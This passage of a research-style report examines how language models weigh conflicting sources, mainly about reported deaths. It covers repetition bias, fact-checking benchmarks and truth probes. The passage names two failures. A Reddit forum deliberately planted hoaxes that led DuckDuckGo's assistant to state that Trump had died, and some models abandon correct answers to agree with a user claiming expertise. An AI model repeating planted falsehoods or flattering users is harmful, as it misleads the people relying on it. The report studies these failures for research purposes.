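When a government table conflicted with a table without a source, repeating the unsourced table shifted the original model's preference towards it by 45.9 points. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model's preference for the government table when nothing was repeated also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. If the shifts are subtracted from these preferences, repetition led the original model to favour the unsourced table by about 16 points, while the trained model still favoured the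 government table by about 12.

In conflicts between government and social media, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce repetition bias without making a model ignore sources. But the student copies the teacher's ranking of sources, including its errors. The training examples also contained no cases in which additional support deserved weight. A model that has learned to disregard repeated copies might also give too little weight to a reporter who independently confirmed Korvane's death in similar words. The researchers acknowledge that in their setting one could delete the duplicate tables. In real search results, duplicates are harder to recognise, and deleting them regardless of source could remove useful evidence.

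### When the model may decline to answer

Forcing a model to choose A or B could create preferences that would not appear if it could decline. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of source types with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the only justified answer when no sources were named, because the two contradictory tables were equally plausible.

Seven of the 13 models gave the option an average probability below 3%. The highest figure was 59.4%, for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, followed by 46.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 43.9% for the largest Llama. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because OLMo-2, which also has 32 billion parameters, gave the option 0.2%.

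Adding source names hardly changed how often most models used the option not to choose, even though the names give a model some reason to choose. Use of the option fell to 45.8% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but rose to 55.9% for the 14-billion-parameter version. When the models did choose, 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

For many death reports, such as the first ones about Dharmendra, the best answer is neither a verdict nor a refusal, so a multiple-choice test can't capture it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes a system whose instructions allow for such an answer. The model first notes whether each document supports an answer, then classifies the conflict, and then writes its reply. It has a fixed phrase for insufficient evidence, but it may not use the phrase just because the documents disagree if it can still give an answer that accounts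 for the disagreement.

### Trusting the better source and getting the answer right

Sarah Kim has no real date of birth, so no model could be right or wrong about it. Schuster's experiments therefore show which sources models prefer, not whether the preference makes them more accurate. In general, government records are probably better evidence of a birth date than an anonymous account. But a model that always put the government first would have believed the Uzbek officials who described Islam Karimov as stable. Schuster and colleagues similarly warn that no ranking of sources is right in every context.

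Testing accuracy requires real claims with known answers. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of them called CONFACT. One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team in response to President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned an article from Iran's Mehr News Agency that repeated the claim and a BBC article in which Pogba called the reports "total fake". These two articles closely resemble the Courier's report and the Post's denial.

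The researchers started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. Using GPT-4, they found 611 claims with pages on both sides, and human annotators confirmed the conflict in 287. The researchers then gave three open-weight models the five most relevant paragraphs for each claim.

Most of the claims were false, so a program that answered "No" to everything would still be right on 79.5% of the 611 claims and 82.2% of the 287. The researchers therefore also calculated an F1 score that averages performance on the true claims and the false ones.

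Ge and colleagues tested a majority vote, in which the model answered the question once for each paragraph and the most common answer won. It was right on 82.9% of the 287 claims, more often than almost every other method. But the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that it identified all 236 false claims and only 2 of the 51 true ones. That is little better than always answering "No", so the high accuracy isn't evidence that the method could recognise a true report. Ge and colleagues attribute the problem to the vote amplifying whatever view is most common in the search results. Another possible cause is that the model answers "No" when a single paragraph doesn't settle the question, in which case the vote mostly counted irrelevant paragraphs.

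When the models instead read all five paragraphs together and answered directly, Llama-3.1 scored 71.4% on the 611 claims and Mistral scored 77.6%. Both had much better F1 scores than the majority vote but were less accurate than a program that always answered "No". GPT-4o had no clear advantage over them.

Ge and colleagues next gave the models information about the publishers, mostly from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Placing a description of the publisher beside each paragraph helped a little. Llama's F1 score for direct answers on the 611 claims rose from 66.1 to 68.0, or to 69.3 when the researchers filled gaps in the ratings with descriptions written by a language model. Mistral's rose from 70.8 to 73.1 and 73.5, respectively. The paper's text reports a 10-point improvement for Llama, but its results table shows no gain that large for direct answers.

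Using credibility to decide which paragraphs a model would read was less successful. Adding a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score lowered Llama's F1 to 62.8. A reputable newspaper that mentions Pogba in passing is less useful than a less reputable one that quotes his denial. Removing unreliable publishers made almost no difference, and giving the models ten paragraphs instead of five did not help.

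People found these judgements difficult too. Of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check marked as unreliable, the annotators rated 69.8% as trustworthy. In a test with 20 claims, four language technology researchers were right about half the time (49.5% without information about the publishers and 50.3% with it), partly because they often answered "unsure".

Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the form of the evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares ordinary text with entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts in short units such as "Korvane – died – 2 March". On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partly correct answers, the model Qwen3-8B scored 86.0 when the evidence agreed, 76.2 when the conflicting evidence was in the text, and 21.9 when it was in the database entries. This suggests that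 the model gave more weight to the database than to the text. Databases are often carefully maintained, but after a person dies, their entry is out of date until someone updates it.

### A third party to the conflict

A model may also have to weigh documents against its stored knowledge and the user's opinion. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested all three together in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They gave 27 models multiple-choice questions on common sense and school mathematics. They preceded each question with an assertion of the right answer, an assertion of a wrong one, a contradictory pair, or no assertion. The same assertions appeared sometimes as the user's belief and sometimes as the content of a document.

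Most models relied more on documents than on users. The researchers calculated how much a correct assertion from each source multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the factor was 10.5 for a document and 7.9 for a user. The document had more influence in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen this preference, since the Llama models favored users before the later stages of training and documents afterwards. But when the assertions fitted the question more naturally and sounded less like a template, the difference in influence between documents and users nearly vanished.

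When a model's answer was wrong and a document or user supplied the right one, the model accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. When the model was right and the document or user was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. The researchers call a model "impressionable" if it accepts at least half of the correct assertions but resists fewer than half of the wrong ones. Between 67% and 96% of the models met this definition, depending on the test.

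Training can make a model harder to mislead, but also less likely to accept corrections. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of every kind, including misleading and contradictory assertions. Its accuracy when all the assertions were wrong rose from 10.7% to 51.7%. Fine-tuning on the same kinds of question without any assertions raised it only to 21.4%, so most of the improvement came from practice with misleading evidence. However, the model accepted only 65% of the corrections it needed, down from 92% before training.

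A simple instruction had a milder effect. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, in the mode where it reasons before answering, to rely only on its own knowledge. It then resisted 56.5% of wrong assertions, up from 45.3%, and accepted correct ones at least as often.

This instruction would be dangerous for death reports. The answers to school mathematics problems don't change, so a model that was right in training is still right. But a model trained before Dharmendra's death that followed this instruction would keep saying he was alive for as long as anyone used it. For a living person, credible new evidence should usually be able to override stored knowledge. Once a death is well established in the training text, stored knowledge deserves more weight, because a later article that quotes the dead person can't be accurate. None of the questions in this study had an answer that could change in only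 one direction, as from alive to dead.

### Working out why the documents disagree

A model that recognised why two articles conflict could treat each case appropriately. Cattan and colleagues tested whether models can recognise this by having them sort their 458 questions, with real search results, into five categories: no conflict, complementary answers, conflicting opinions, outdated information, or misinformation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 65.3%, while GPT-4o scored 59.2%. Always choosing "no conflict", the most common category, would have scored 35%.

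The researchers then checked whether each response suited the kind of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, 59% to 68% of responses did. Many more, 87% to 92%, passed the usual test of whether the right answer appears somewhere in the response.

The gap is partly due to responses that give both the right answer and a wrong one. One question was when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out. The correct date was 4 April 2017, but one website gave 30 May. A model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May. This answer passes the usual test, even though the model invented a distinction to make both websites right. In Korvane's case, the same habit might produce an answer saying that she died on Monday night and is now recovering from her operation.

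Telling the models the true category raised the share of suitable responses by an average of 24 percentage points. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 36.2% to 87.9% on conflicting opinions, but only from 74.2% to 80.3% on outdated information and misinformation, which the researchers combined. The gains differ because a model told that opinions differ can simply describe both sides, while a model told that one of two articles is out of date still has to find out which.

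These figures are somewhat uncertain because a version of Gemini also judged whether the responses were suitable. It agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100. The test also included too few cases of misinformation to show much about hoaxes.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Schuster's group did not let models reason step by step before answering. Doing so might reduce repetition bias, because a model that writes out who reported what could notice that two tables came from the same account. The other studies offer some indirect evidence, but the gains in them are uneven.

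In the CONFACT tests, asking models to write out their reasoning raised Llama's F1 score on the 611 claims from 66.1 to 68.5 and Mistral's from 70.8 to 71.5. On the 287 claims that people had also found contradictory, the same request lowered Qwen-2's score from 67.8 to 64.3. In Cattan's tests, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode increased the share of suitable responses from 65.7% to 68.3%, but slightly fewer responses contained the right answer.

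Li's group found a larger difference. Qwen3-8B resisted about 18% of wrong assertions when it answered at once and about 45% when it reasoned first, although these figures come from separate parts of the study and may not be exactly comparable. However, half of the questions were mathematics problems, and reasoning raised the model's accuracy on those from 50% to 95% when no assertions were present. A model that can work out the answer to a problem has good grounds to reject a false one, but it cannot work out in the same way whether Korvane died on Monday. Reasoning can help it compare dates, notice copied wording or consider who had a motive to lie, but none of these studies measured how well models do that.

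The studies by Schuster, Ge, Li, Cattan and their colleagues also tested older models, none of them a frontier model released in 2026. Newer models may resist repetition better, as the largest Llama did when warned, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Their documents didn't change while the model answered, whereas a live search about a reported death can return different pages an hour later.

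## What AI search assistants do with live reports of a death

A search assistant writes its answer from web pages it finds when the user asks a question. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, for example, generates a brief answer and links to one or two sources, according to the company's help pages. In June 2026, Search Assist gave the answer that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

### The rabies hoax

The technology site Futurism first reported the incident, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* dates to 25 June. Someone typed "when did trump die of rabies", and Search Assist replied that Trump had reportedly died on 7 June, after Vice President JD Vance died of the same disease.

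The answer cited two pages. One was an article on the site of WKNA 49, which looked like a local broadcaster in West Virginia. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* reports that, in the WKNA 49 article, Trump let Vance bite him because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had suggested that rabies could confer "superpowers". The other page was a genuine ABC News report, unrelated to Trump, about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies.

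A false story that Vance had died of rabies was a favourite joke on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Its moderator told the Brazilian magazine Exame that he had started the forum purely out of hatred for generative AI (*Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário*, 2026). Members mourned Vance in dozens of posts, and one forged a tribute from Trump. They also complained about AI systems that called the story satire, and one member named Google's. These complaints suggest that some assistants handled the hoax correctly. But the AI search assistant from Brave, which makes a web browser, repeated the claim that Vance had died.

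DuckDuckGo admitted the error and fixed the result. Its representative wrote on Reddit that someone had deliberately tricked Search Assist and that the company would improve how it handles such cases, according to *Обманутый пользователями соцсети ИИ "похоронил" Трампа*, a report by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. A Brave representative said in a statement quoted by IBTimes UK that search engines "are not oracles of truth" and encouraged users to check claims.

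### What caused the false answer?

The answer, its two citations and the forum's posts are all on record. The published accounts don't establish which other pages Search Assist retrieved, who runs the WKNA site, how many people saw the answer before journalists did, or which language model wrote it. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI that DuckDuckGo uses, but the list also covers its separate chat service.

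Explanations of the cause are therefore partly conjecture. Dellinger blames both a coordinated attack and an assistant that hallucinated connections between its sources. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) gives data poisoning as the cause, a term that usually means corrupting the text on which a model trains. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, thinks the model retrieved planted text and summarised it without properly assessing whether the source was reliable, and that it invented nothing.

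Ferdinand's explanation fits the evidence best. The forum only began in January 2026 and the WKNA article dates from June, so neither had much time to enter the training text of a model already in service. The answer also cited the article and gave its date. But the ABC citation is harder to explain as faithful summary, which gives Dellinger's view some support. RTVI suggests that the assistant took the death in Ohio as confirmation of Trump's. The assistant may instead have attached the link merely because the page was about rabies.

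Reddit's role is also uncertain. Exame and the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* both report that the assistant drew on Reddit posts. Neither of the two pages it cited was on Reddit, but an assistant can read pages it doesn't cite. It seems clearer that the joke reached the assistant through WKNA, which RTVI describes as a fake local outlet full of AI-generated stories, some with screenshots from r/poisonai.

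The operator of WKNA may have known the posts were a joke, or a program that collects popular posts may have treated the joke as news and rewritten it as an article. In that case, one AI system wrote the article and a second relied on it because it looked like a news report. Either way, the forum and the article were not independent sources, so a thousand posts about Vance added no evidence for what WKNA published.

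If the WKNA article was the only page in the model's context that reported Trump's death, repetition bias can't explain the answer. The assistant would then have accepted an extraordinary claim from a single source with no good record, in an article about superpowers. Most readers would have been suspicious of the article from its tone alone.

### A question that assumes the death

Someone who asks "when did Trump die of rabies" is asking for a date, and the WKNA article contained one. To answer correctly, a search assistant has to reject the assumption that he died of rabies, which is harder for a system built to find what the user asked for.

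The wording also affects which pages the search finds. Any report of Trump giving a speech after 7 June would have refuted the story, but such a report would be unlikely to mention rabies, so it would match the query badly. The ABC report matched "die of rabies" well, which probably explains why Search Assist found it. If the user had asked "Is Donald Trump alive?", the search would probably have returned recent news about him. None of the accounts mentions anyone trying this on the same day, so we don't know whether the assistant would have answered correctly.

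The query's wording could hide evidence that Trump was alive, but not reports of a real death. If he had died of rabies, every obituary would have contained the words in the query, and by 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, the results would have been full of obituaries. ABC News would certainly have reported his death, yet the ABC page that Search Assist cited was about an unrelated person in Ohio.

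A model that receives only one or two pages can't learn anything from this silence, because it doesn't meet Goldberg's condition that a report would have reached it. The search engine can count how many established outlets match the query, but this helps only if its developers pass the count on to the model. A second search for the person's name alone would also work, because one reliable sighting after the supposed date of death shows that the report was false.

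Such sightings are easy to find for a president. At the end of August 2025, the hashtag #trumpisdead trended on X, and millions of people made or watched videos speculating that Trump had died or fallen gravely ill. Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2025), writing for PolitiFact, pointed to photographs of him leaving the White House to play golf and to his live remarks there on 2 September. For a retired minister like Edda Korvane, the last dated sighting might be months old.

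### A disease that nobody had denied

Some falsehoods have no competing source. Feltman's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes an experiment with bixonimania, a skin condition that a researcher had invented. Several popular chatbots might have offered it as a diagnosis to someone who asked about sore, itchy eyes. That user would not have assumed anything about bixonimania, so this kind of error doesn't require a leading question.

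Doctors don't publish articles denying the existence of diseases they have never heard of, so an assistant that looks for disagreement between its sources about a made-up disease will find none, and may take this for agreement. The only warning is that textbooks and hospitals, which would normally describe a real condition, don't mention it. This is weaker evidence than a lack of obituaries for a president who is reported dead, because most medical websites might also omit a real but very rare disease.

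A death hoax about an obscure person resembles bixonimania in this respect. If only one page reports that a retired schoolteacher has died, her family may not know about the page, and no newspaper will bother to refute it. The assistant can still say that it has found only one report, from an unfamiliar site.

### Do corrections repair the answer?

Brave's representative argued that search results adapt, because articles exposing a planted story soon appear alongside it. Tom's Guide found that Search Assist no longer repeated the rabies story. The reason could be DuckDuckGo's fix, the new articles, or both.

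Corrections can also mislead an assistant. Dellinger's article opens with a deadpan statement that Trump has died of rabies caught from Vance, and attributes the news to DuckDuckGo's AI only in the next sentence. A system that read just the first sentence could count the correction as another report of the death. Tom's Guide, while explaining how the false story had spread, called WKNA "an official news channel". If RTVI is right that the site is a fake, this mistake could make the next assistant that looks it up more likely to trust it.

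The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) provides broader evidence that corrections aren't enough. In August 2026 it asked AI chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

The two kinds of failure have different causes. Before a correction exists, a model has to detect a falsehood from signs such as a weak source, an implausible claim or a lack of other reports. Afterwards, it can find the correction and rely on it. If it still gets the answer wrong, either the search missed the correction or the model gave it too little weight. An audit that saved the retrieved pages along with the answers could show developers whether to fix the search or the model.

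### When an assistant misses something real

An assistant can also deny an event that has happened. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, users of X shared a screenshot in which Meta's AI chatbot had searched for news of him and "didn't find anything about an assassination attempt". DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) found the same screenshot on three accounts, which accused the chatbot of censorship. The three posts count as only one piece of evidence because they share a screenshot, and screenshots are easy to fake. But a Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that people had been seeing "incomplete, inconsistent, or out of date information" on the topic and that the company was working on a fix.

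Trump survived, but an assistant that made the same error after a killing would insist that a dead person was alive. One possible cause is outdated stored knowledge. Suppose a model's training text ended 300 days ago, when Korvane was alive, and she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day. The probability that she has died since is about 3%. "Korvane is alive" is a good guess, but one credible report should overturn it. A model that treats its stored knowledge as current may instead dismiss the report as a hoax. This error is especially likely when a death is sudden, because nothing in the training text makes the death seem likely.

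Searching doesn't always help, since early reports can produce the same error. The first articles about a shooting may accurately report that the victim is in hospital. If the victim dies an hour later, those articles stay online and may outnumber the newer ones for a while. An assistant that goes by the number of pages or ignores when they were published will keep describing the person as injured.

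Old fact-checks, like those of the first reports about Dharmendra, can also mislead an assistant that ignores dates. They come from careful sources, so a system that ranks pages only by credibility is especially likely to rely on them.

Protecting an assistant against hoaxes can make it slower to accept real deaths. Suppose developers require reports from three independent outlets before it states that someone has died. This would delay the answer by minutes for a president. It might take a day for Korvane, and the third report might never come for a schoolteacher. The delay matters less if the assistant can give an intermediate answer, such as "The *Meridale Courier* reports that she died on Monday, but no other outlet has confirmed it," which is accurate whether or not the *Courier* is right.

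### What audits can measure

The rabies case doesn't show how often assistants invent or miss deaths, because members of r/poisonai can try many questions on many assistants and publicise only the false answers. An audit gives a better estimate because the auditors choose the questions beforehand and count the correct answers too.

Still, if auditors choose only false claims, the failure rate applies only to questions about such claims. Suppose an assistant repeats 30% of them, and one in every 1,000 questions people ask is about such a claim. Then 3 in every 10,000 answers would repeat a false claim. That average would understate the risk during a popular death hoax, when thousands of people might ask about the same false report.

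Auditors can only test assistants on falsehoods they have noticed, which are likely to be popular ones with published corrections. These may be easier for an assistant than a new hoax. But auditors may also prefer claims that have already fooled an assistant, which would make the test harder than ordinary use. A leading question such as "When did Trump die of rabies?" invites an error that a neutral one such as "How is Trump?" does not, so auditors should report results for the two kinds separately.

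Small audits can't rank assistants precisely. Suppose auditors test an assistant on ten false claims, each worded three ways, and it repeats the falsehood in nine of its 30 answers. If the answers were independent, the margin of error around that 30% rate would be about 16 percentage points either way. In practice it would be wider, because an assistant that repeats a false claim in response to one wording will often repeat it in response to another.

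A test of only false claims also rewards an assistant for denying everything, much as the many false claims in CONFACT rewarded a program that always answered "No". Auditors could avoid this by pairing each death hoax with a real death that newspapers had reported equally recently. Suppose an assistant says "dead" for 90% of the real deaths and 30% of the hoaxes, which gives that answer a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of the death reports in circulation were true, a user who heard "dead" from this assistant should put the probability that the person had died at 75%. Auditors can't calculate the ratio from hoaxes alone, because they also need to know how often the assistant says "dead" for real deaths.

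## Whether models represent truth apart from what is commonly said

A search assistant that repeats a hoax may be unable to distinguish the false claim from a true one, or it may process the two differently and repeat the hoax anyway. Researchers look for these differences with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). If a probe could show whether Edda Korvane is dead, nobody would need to weigh the Courier's report against the Post's.

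### Four things a probe might detect

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true (relies on it when answering and reasoning), whether people commonly say it, or whether a reliable-sounding author would say it. "Paris is in France" has all four properties, so finding out which one a probe detects requires statements that have some of them but not others.

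| Statement | True? | Does the model treat it as true? | Do people commonly say it? | Would a reliable-sounding author say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", for a model that has learned some astronomy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Cakes bake best at 450°F", for a model that developers have trained to accept it | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Dharmendra has died", on the morning of 11 November 2025, for a model trained before then | No | No | Yes | Yes |

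Together, these three statements separate every pair of the four properties. The statement about Mercury separates what people commonly say from the other three properties, and the one about cakes separates what the model treats as true from the other three. The one about Dharmendra, whose death several large newsrooms had wrongly reported, separates truth from what a reliable-sounding author would say.

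### How researchers train and test a probe

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, recorded the list at the full stop of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By that point the model has processed the whole sentence. They labelled each sentence true or false, subtracted the average list from every list, and fitted a probe of the form

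p(true) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list for one sentence and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and sums the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving along it in the space of activations leads from false sentences towards true ones.

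The researchers trained the probe on 1,116 sentences about cities and tested it on 478 others. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always reverses the order scores 0.

If a probe trained on sentences about cities scores well on new sentences about cities, that shows only that something in the activations correlates with truth in sentences of that kind. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that truth directions also worked on other topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier type of probe failed when they negated the statements.

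In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation involving two directions. One separates true from false statements in general. The other does so for affirmative statements but gives the reverse answer for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions.

Poulis and colleagues found that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on sentences such as "Paris is not in Australia", so it labeled nearly every true one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. A probe that reads an early layer may therefore detect a sentence's structure as much as its truth.

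### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labels needs people who know the answers, and in a dispute like Korvane's nobody yet does. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It answers each question both ways, for example "Is Edda Korvane dead? Yes" and "Is Edda Korvane dead? No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a low value of

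[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% to everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the probabilities is near zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

But properties other than truth can also hold for exactly one statement in each pair. A probe that gives 1 to the statement with such a property and 0 to the other has a loss of zero. "The Courier reported it" is such a property if the Courier has taken a side on every question, and "most people say it" is another if most people have a view. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar and colleagues, is the best-known statement of this objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains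 that the search first removes the difference in wording between the "Yes" and "No" versions. The most prominent remaining difference need not be knowledge.

The loss is also the same for a probe and its mirror image, which gives 0 to every true statement and 1 to every false one. As with truth discovery algorithms, a few confirmed answers are enough to show which of the two to use, but they don't show that the probe will be right when common opinion is wrong.

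### Why predicting text could create a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why such directions exist. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a falsehood early in a document can better predict what follows.

Their evidence from real text is modest. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. However, such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies two rumours would count as containing two falsehoods.

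To test the mechanism, the researchers trained very small models on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. An example would be "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were the correct ones, and otherwise both were random. A model that works out from the first attribute which case it is in can predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, the average saving per sequence, in bits, is

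H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a sequence is true provides 1 bit of information when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. They memorised each subject's usual attribute within about 1,000 batches of training text, but a probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500.

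The separation between true and false statements comes from comparing the attribute the model predicts with the one in the text. The two largely cancel out in the activations if the text gives Paris as France's capital, but leave a larger remainder if it gives Rome. Rescaling the activations to a standard size then lets a linear probe detect this difference and makes the model less confident in its memorised facts after a false statement.

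Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model, behaved similarly. Putting two false sentences rather than true ones before a question about the language someone speaks cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 4.6. Shifting the activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again, so the direction does affect what the model writes.

In the small models, though, "true" means only "the attribute that usually follows this subject in the training text". If somebody replaced every usual attribute with a false one, training would proceed the same way, and the probe would label the falsehoods true. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that correct answers had no advantage over answers from one consistent false rule. The small models also had no rule that a person can't be both alive and dead, which the researchers list among the features of real text they left out.

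*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), by Joshi and colleagues, proposes instead that a model groups authors with shared features into "personas", such as careful encyclopedia writers, and uses these groups to distinguish true from false statements. The model can then do so even on subjects it has not seen those authors write about. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes true and false claims are worded differently, whereas their small models had no such difference to rely on.

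Both processes may operate in a large model, and either could lead it to misjudge a death report. A direction based on personas would favour India Today's premature report of Dharmendra's death, because it read like the work of a careful newsroom, while one based on frequency would favour a hoax that enough pages had copied.

### Do probes work beyond the statements they learned from?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the others.

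The probes' success on fiction suggests that they detect something broader than truth about the world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true in the test, although Frodo never existed. A reliable author would write that sentence, and people commonly say it.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than chance at detecting when a model had abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. To test this, the researchers recorded a model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. For the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on this task before that training and 0.62 after it.

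A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, even if a probe trained on a single kind doesn't find it. But shifting the activations along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while shifting them along more specialised directions increased it. The model may have a general signal of truth without using it much.

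More complicated statements are also difficult for probes. Poulis and colleagues tried sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, but one trained on the same task with two cities scored only 0.57. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Judging a death report often requires similar steps, such as checking whether an interview took place before or after the reported death.

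*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that true and false statements become harder for probes to separate as their wording becomes less like ordinary training text. The researchers added typing errors to statements, changed their word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested over 2,000 probes on ten models. Because they trained new probes on the altered statements, they attribute the decline to the models' representations and not to probes that had learned the wrong wording. The decline occurred even for questions that the model had answered correctly.

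### Truth, obedience and playing a part

A probe can pass tests on new topics and still detect something that only correlates with truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by constructing cases where the usual correlation is reversed.

In one set, earlier examples in the context rewarded wrong answers, so a wrong answer became more likely than the right one. In another, the model played a character who held a false belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but had no instruction to state it. In a third, the instructions required an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the wrong answer "[11]" met this requirement, but the correct answer "(13)" did not.

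The researchers also had models play characters who reject established facts, such as flat-earthers and medieval doctors. They placed true and false answers after the same character description, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the description. The table gives AUROC scores in Llama 3.3 70B for three of the eight earlier probes and for the researchers' new probe.

| What the probe learned from | True and false answers, same character | Wrong answer more likely | Character believes the wrong answer | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
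|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false factual statements | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same request | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Factual statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores near zero in the last column mean that the earlier probes nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. They had learned to detect obedience at least as much as truth, because the two had gone together in their training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about models that follow instructions. If the truth and the prescribed answer always coincide in the examples, a probe can't learn which to detect, even when the truth can still be read from the activations.

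The researchers designed the new probe's training examples to remove these particular confusions, which makes its perfect scores less impressive. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4, a newer model from Google, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the three constructed sets but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

von Klinski and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly when it was not playing a part. Their study therefore distinguishes a model's usual view from its role, but it can't distinguish that view from the truth.

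### Common misconceptions

The clearest way to separate truth from popularity is to use claims that many people get wrong. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and politics, most of them about misconceptions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original study found that larger models tended to be less truthful. A larger model can imitate its training text more closely, including the misconceptions. That study tested models older than today's assistants, so the result is better evidence about imitation than about current systems.

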